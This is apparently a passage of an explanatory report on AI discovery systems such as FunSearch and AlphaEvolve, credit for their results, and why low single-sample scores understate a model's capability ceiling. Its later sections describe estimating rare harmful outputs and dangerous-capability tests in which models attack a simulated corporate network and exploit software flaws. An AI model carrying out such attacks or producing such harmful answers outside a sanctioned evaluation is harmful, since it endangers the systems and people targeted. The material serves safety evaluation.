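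The AlphaEvolve-style search, which ran on OpenEvolve, made only 20 edits in each case and first scored 1 on the 7th edit in one and the 11th in the other. Each edited program could call the checker up to 1,000 times. Xu and colleagues didn't match the budgets, so the results don't show which method is more efficient. People designed the greedy search, whereas the language model wrote its own, starting from a program that proposed nothing and 16 examples of valid sets that were one point too small.

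### Conventional optimisers on AlphaEvolve's problems

Conventional software has done better than AlphaEvolve on some packing problems. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote several of AlphaEvolve's problems as equations and inequalities and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP. These solvers divide the possible solutions into regions, calculate a limit on how good any solution in each region can be, and discard regions that can't beat the best solution so far. Both solvers matched AlphaEvolve's results and in several cases improved on them.

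In their later paper on packing, Berthold and colleagues report a sum of radii of 2.93957 for 32 circles in a square, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. They also packed 11 cubes of side 1 into a cube of side 2.89445. The record had stood at 2.9121 since 1998, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 2.894531. Their runs typically took up to about four hours on one processor core.

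neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, an account by one of the researchers behind AlphaEvolve's 67-problem study, makes a similar comparison. It says that AlphaEvolve often does about as well as an expert user of traditional optimisation software might.

The two approaches also overlap. Berthold and colleagues mention an OpenEvolve study in which the language model ended up writing a program that called a standard optimiser. The model did part of the expert's job by choosing a suitable method and setting it up.

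*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) deliberately combined the approaches. The model writes three functions, one to create an arrangement, one to improve it and one to disturb it. A conventional method called basin-hopping then alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a new arrangement only if it is at least as good as the current one. The table shows the side length of the smallest hexagon into which each method packed hexagons of side 1.

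| Hexagons | Earlier human record | Solvers | ImprovEvolve | After human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.92451 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.94165 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | 4.26900 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | 4.52788 | 4.5275 | 4.5275 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | 4.61362 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | 5.40001 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

AlphaEvolve had reached 3.9301 for 11 hexagons and 3.9419 for 12, so both the solvers and ImprovEvolve beat it. ImprovEvolve matched or slightly beat the solvers on 11, 12 and 16 hexagons. On the other three sizes, it caught up only after an expert edited its program to use a different optimiser, softer penalties and some looser limits.

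Packing records are therefore poor evidence that a discovery required a language model. But the solvers need a problem that people can write as a manageable list of inequalities, and the number of inequalities in a packing grows with the square of the number of objects. On the cap set problem, FunSearch found more of the target sets than a SAT solver did when neither had extra information. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude cheaper where one applies, but that some tasks, such as programming, have no ready-made solver.

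### Separating the four contributions

A result from a generate-and-verify system depends on the model, the search procedure, the evaluator and the human formulation of the problem. To isolate the contribution of one of these, researchers have to change it and keep the other three fixed.

| Contribution | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Smaller Gemini models in a Lean prover | Solved none of nine Erdős problems, all of which the larger model solved |
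| Search procedure | Independent samples instead of evolution, with equal tokens | Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons |
| Evaluator | GPT-4 judged its own answers | Results fell below those of its first answers |
| Formulation | Eight polynomials instead of four in the uncertainty inequality | Improved the bound about 20 times as much as search alone had |

The evaluator experiment used graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Kambhampati and colleagues write that GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

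Their work also provides a good test of whether the filter alone explains the results. In Blocks World, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of problems. When a program checked each plan and reported the errors, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions, which makes no difference to a conventional planner or to the checker. With the same kind of feedback, the success rate was only about 10%, because the model rarely produced plausible plans. These are old models, and newer ones may do much better on the disguised problems. But the comparison shows that a perfect filter achieves little in 15 rounds when the candidates are bad.

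*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a similar result for proofs about software. The full system, with a model trained for the task, had a success rate of 70.0%. Versions with an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model did much worse, although adding tree search helped them. Other parts of the system also mattered when the model was weak. A procedure that revised faulty steps let the system prove 11.8% of 220 theorems for which fewer than 5% of the model's proposed steps were valid.

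How a problem is formulated matters even without a language model. Berthold and colleagues gave a solver 750 polygon-packing problems, with and without a rule that the centres of any two polygons must be at least a certain distance apart. The rule is redundant, because polygons that don't overlap always satisfy it. The solver found a packing for 734 of the problems with the rule and 416 without it.

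Kravatskiy and colleagues' comparison comes closer to testing how the formulation of a problem affects a language model's results. Under the same evolutionary settings and time limits, asking for one complete packing program gave 3.9296 for 11 hexagons, while asking for three separate functions gave 3.9245. The complete program also produced overlapping hexagons when the researchers tried it on 12.

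These experiments measure how much a change matters, but they can't divide the credit into percentages. If a result needs both the model and the evaluator, removing either one loses the whole result, so each would get 100% of the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, would give 25% to each of four necessary parts, no matter how easy one of them was to provide.

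A more informative question is which part was hard to replace. The cap set evaluator is a few lines of code that a programmer could have written decades earlier, but having it didn't give anyone a set of 512 points. Lean is much harder to build, but it is a general tool, and crediting its developers with every proof it accepts would be like crediting a journal's referees with the theorems they approve.

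### Credit for people and evidence about models

A mathematician may also try many approaches before one works, and the failures don't reduce the mathematician's credit for the final proof. The comparison is weaker for repeated sampling, because each sample starts afresh, while a person usually learns from a failed attempt. Provers that use Lean's error messages to revise their proofs are closer to the human case.

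The best case for crediting people in FunSearch is the symmetry that led to its strongest capacity bounds. Davis gives the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for this step, saying that Ellenberg spotted the symmetry in a program FunSearch had found. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alexander Novikov of the FunSearch team says instead that "we noticed" symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs. In both accounts, the search produced the pattern first, and people then recognised it and saw how to use it.

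Dividing the credit also requires information that developers often leave out. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) was more impressed by the system than he had been by FunSearch, particularly by the range of problems and the much smaller number of samples. But he asked DeepMind to publish the human time, computing and number of attempts with different settings that each result had taken, including for the failures. The later 67-problem study reported failures and preparation times, which were part of what he had requested.

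Who deserves credit for a discovery is a separate question from what the discovery shows about the model's abilities. A student who solves a problem after a teacher's hint deserves less credit, but has still shown that they can do the remaining steps. Similarly, the people who wrote FunSearch's skeleton deserve much of the credit for the cap set, but the model's functions still show that it could write useful variations far more often than random mutation could.

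Davis's conclusion about mathematical reasoning is reasonable for FunSearch, whose prompts barely mentioned the problem. It doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, whose prompts can describe the problem in detail, or to theorem provers.

Marcus's point about problem-specific code also applies to fewer cases now. OpenAI's model produced most of its October 2026 results from a single prompt, so a filter had no large pool of samples to choose from. OpenAI did select the successes from about 4,000 problems, but it kept one in 11, which is less selection than random typing would need to get a single character right.

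## What a low single-sample score says about a model's ceiling

A model that fails at a task 999 times out of 1,000 can still be used to solve it when samples take little compute to generate and are easy to check, because users can discard the failures and don't have to accept a typical sample. A low success rate is a better sign of inability in people, since an accountant who gets only one sum in a thousand right can't add.

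A model's capability ceiling is the hardest task it can complete with the best available prompts, tools, attempts and checks. A single-sample score measures how often the model succeeds with one particular setup. A low score is much weaker evidence of where the ceiling is than a high score, which sets a minimum for it.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model's success rate on a problem is p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, n failures in a row rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest success rate not ruled out is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

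| Failures in a row | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of success in 1,000 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3% |

A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a 3% success rate. At that rate, 1,000 more tries would all fail only about once in ten trillion times. Showing that 1,000 tries have at most a 5% chance of producing at least one success takes about 58,000 failures. At 10 cents a sample, ruling out the search this way would cost $5,800, compared with $100 to run the 1,000 tries.

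The bound is an upper limit on the success rate, not an estimate of it, because the true rate may be zero. After 100 failures, the chance of a later success depends on which rates seemed likely beforehand. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, 1,000 more tries have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. If there was a 50% chance that the rate was exactly zero, and all other rates were equally likely, this falls to 0.9%. It is 11% if the 50% chance of zero remains but small rates get more weight, so that each tenfold range from one in a million to 100% is equally likely.

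### Estimating rates too small to observe

Several methods estimate the rate of a rare output without tens of thousands of samples. Most come from research on harmful outputs, where a rare failure matters because people use the models billions of times.

Researchers who know the exact text they are looking for can calculate a model's chance of producing it by multiplying the token probabilities, without sampling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends this to near-copies of training texts by searching through likely continuations. In one example, the search showed that the model would produce a near-copy at least about 1% of the time. It used about as much compute as 20 samples, and ordinary sampling with that much compute found nothing. The same calculation with a known proof would give a lower bound on a model's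 success rate for a solved problem. The bound would usually be tiny, because a correct proof can be worded in so many ways. The calculation isn't possible for an open problem, because nobody has a proof to look for.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activations to make such answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

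Researchers also sampled the unaltered models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single sample, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A judge model labelled the answers, and if it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would be flagged at least once by mistake. But only 17.9% of requests were flagged for Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74.0%, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

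Importance sampling is harder to use for discoveries because it needs an altered model that finds the solution more often. Some versions search for prompts that trigger the behaviour instead of altering the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest behaviours this search often finds no such prompt, and the estimate is then zero. So a zero from this method is weak evidence that the behaviour never occurs.

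Another approach forecasts how likely the best prompt in a large set is to produce a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability, p, for each test prompt. They fitted a line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p), plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The fitted line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the top prompt's −log p by the same factor. For example, if the top prompt has p = 1 in 10,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000, the forecast is about 1 in 180 among 10,000 prompts and 1 in 50 among 100,000.

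When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a lot. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

The forecasting method did worse on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, where p was the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is that the larger set of prompts being forecast can contain a rare kind that is missing from the smaller set used to make the forecast. In an example they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for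 another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

When the researchers told AlphaEvolve that better Nikodym sets existed, it immediately found much better ones. A forecast of its capability ceiling based on prompts without that hint would probably have been too low.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict coverage from an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem. Extending a power law from so few samples worked badly and sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems. They did better by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and by giving more samples to the problems with the fewest successes. But they couldn't test the method on rates below about 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that every problem has a success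 rate above zero, so its predicted coverage always approaches 100% as samples increase. It can therefore estimate how many samples a problem might take, but not whether the model can solve it.

### The same models with and without a proof checker

A more direct approach is to give a model better tools and see how much its score rises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) does this with a Google DeepMind benchmark of 7,559 statements written in Lean. The comparison uses 100 of them, chosen at random from those that aren't open problems. Fifty are solved research problems, seven are textbook results, and the other 43 are mostly simple statements that test or support definitions.

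In the one-shot condition, each model had to write a complete proof without running Lean or using any other tool, and its score is the average of ten runs. With tools, it had a single run, in which it could run Lean, read the errors and edit its proof.

| Model | One-shot | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

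The tools added 29 to 36 percentage points, much more than the 12-point gap between the best and worst of these models in the one-shot condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose even more, from 22.2% to 66.0%, when it was part of a development version of AlphaProof Nexus. That system also includes AlphaProof, which scored up to 48.7% alone, so the gain can't all be attributed to Gemini.

Repeating the one-shot test would have revealed much less. Luna's ten one-shot scores had a standard deviation of only 1.0 points, which means that it solved much the same problems each time. With 100 problems and independent attempts, the variance of the score, in squared points, is the sum of p(1 − p) over the problems. Going from one try to k tries raises the chance of solving a problem by

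(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(k−1)) ≤ (k − 1)·p(1 − p).

Ten one-shot tries per problem would therefore have added at most about nine points to Luna's score, while the tools added 35.5. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but even three times that limit would be less than the tools added. Pass@10 without tools would have underestimated Luna almost as badly as pass@1 did.

For some problems, the true success rate is zero. A later audit found that four of the 100 statements can't be proved as written because of translation errors, so no model could score above 96%.

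The benchmark also has a set of 100 open problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them on modest budgets. Seventeen have since moved to the solved category. Thirteen of these have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to have been settled earlier. People and other systems contributed, so this doesn't show that the original three systems could have solved any of them with more tries. But their 0% score was a poor guide to how hard the problems were.

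### Longer attempts or more of them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured similar effects outside formal mathematics. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

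On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. These figures count a question as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

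They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Separate attempts helped the newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long attempt, although this test had only 12 problems. Splitting the budget across attempts can end each one too soon.

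A larger token budget doesn't always help much. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, but raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. Such a plateau may be due to the setup, since a model might do better with different tools or a different prompt.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model's capability as a curve of performance against compute. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about four hours when given 50 million.

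AISI also analysed 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. The fewest tokens used in any successful attempt at a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, so failures on these tasks are the weakest evidence about the model's ability.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

These choices matter most when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous. In one AISI test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, a test with only one attempt would miss the capability four times out of five. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with a token budget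 below 30 million.

Averages can also hide rare successes. In AISI's earlier tests on a 32-step corporate network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, while the best run in the study completed 22. AISI acknowledges that its cybersecurity tests use too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

*Section 3*, a set of notes on the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists a pass@1 of 83% on 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. In another test, the model had five tries at exploiting each of 50 types of Firefox crash. Failing all five tries on one type would rule out only success rates above 45% for that type.

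Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one suite and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. The two figures aren't comparable, because a model can solve most challenges at least once even if most of its attempts fail. In a third test, on real software and hardware, the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges. It still found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, and an attacker may need only one.

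Under one of OpenAI's two criteria for its highest level of cybersecurity risk, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The criterion gives no success rate or number of attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra reaches the level "with the right tools and access", which is a judgement about its ceiling.

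Time and token limits can also change the results. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes two tests of exploit writing in which Claude Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 a few days after publication because one section gave a limit of one million tokens when the budget had been unlimited. Without the correction, readers could have thought that the result might improve with more tokens.

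For some tasks, even these budgets are small. AISI reports that one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Why a rare success may be worth little

For most everyday questions, the single-sample score is the right measure. If a model answers a medical question correctly 30% of the time, a patient who asks once gets a wrong answer 70% of the time. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including a correct answer, but conflicting answers may not help much if the patient can't check them.

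Some of a model's success on a test can also come from feedback rather than from the ability the test is meant to measure. A model told whether each short answer is right can keep guessing until one is, but nobody can provide this feedback on a question whose answer is unknown. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic when a check already exists, as with running code or formal proofs.

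High-budget tests measure a whole system, including its tools, its prompts and the people who designed them. That makes them the right tests for predicting what someone could do with the model, but less useful for comparing two models unless both have the same tools and budget.

Some failed attempts do more than waste computing time. A failed cyberattack can alert the defenders, and a failed experiment can use up material that is hard to replace. In these cases, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries may be useless.

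### How low a success rate can be

These objections can be combined into one condition. Suppose a success is worth V, and each sample costs c to generate and v to check. The evaluator wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad answers, and discovering such a mistake costs L. Each failed attempt also does damage worth d. A search that continues until it finds a real solution pays for itself on average if each sample's expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

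pV > c + v + (1 − p)(fL + d).

The lowest worthwhile success rate is therefore

p* = (c + v + fL + d)/(V + fL + d).

The table shows p* when a success is worth $10,000 and a sample costs 10 cents.

| Situation | Lowest worthwhile rate |
|---|---|
| Free and perfect automatic check | 1 in 100,000 |
| Free check that accepts 1 in 1,000 bad answers, each costing $500 to discover | 1 in 17,000 |
| Expert charges $500 to check each answer | 1 in 20 |
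| Perfect check, but each failure does $2,000 of damage | 1 in 6 |

So the same model, at the same success rate, can be valuable for finding proofs in Lean and useless for writing proofs that a mathematician has to read. The condition also assumes that p is above zero and that the searcher can run enough samples. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p samples, which is 300,000 in the first row at the lowest worthwhile rate.

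A search can be worthwhile even if the model isn't highly capable. If a random generator with the same evaluator could find the solution using the same resources, the success is little evidence of the model's capability. A low success rate is evidence of high capability when the task is hard and the best alternative would need much more resources per success. FunSearch's discovery of a full admissible set met this condition, since random mutation never found one.

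The condition also explains why ruling out a capability by sampling is so expensive. If failures do no damage and the check is perfect, p* is (c + v)/V. Showing that the true rate is below p* takes about 3/p* failures, each costing c + v, so the total cost is about 3V. An evaluator would therefore spend about $30,000 to rule out a worthwhile search for a $10,000 solution, whatever the price per sample.
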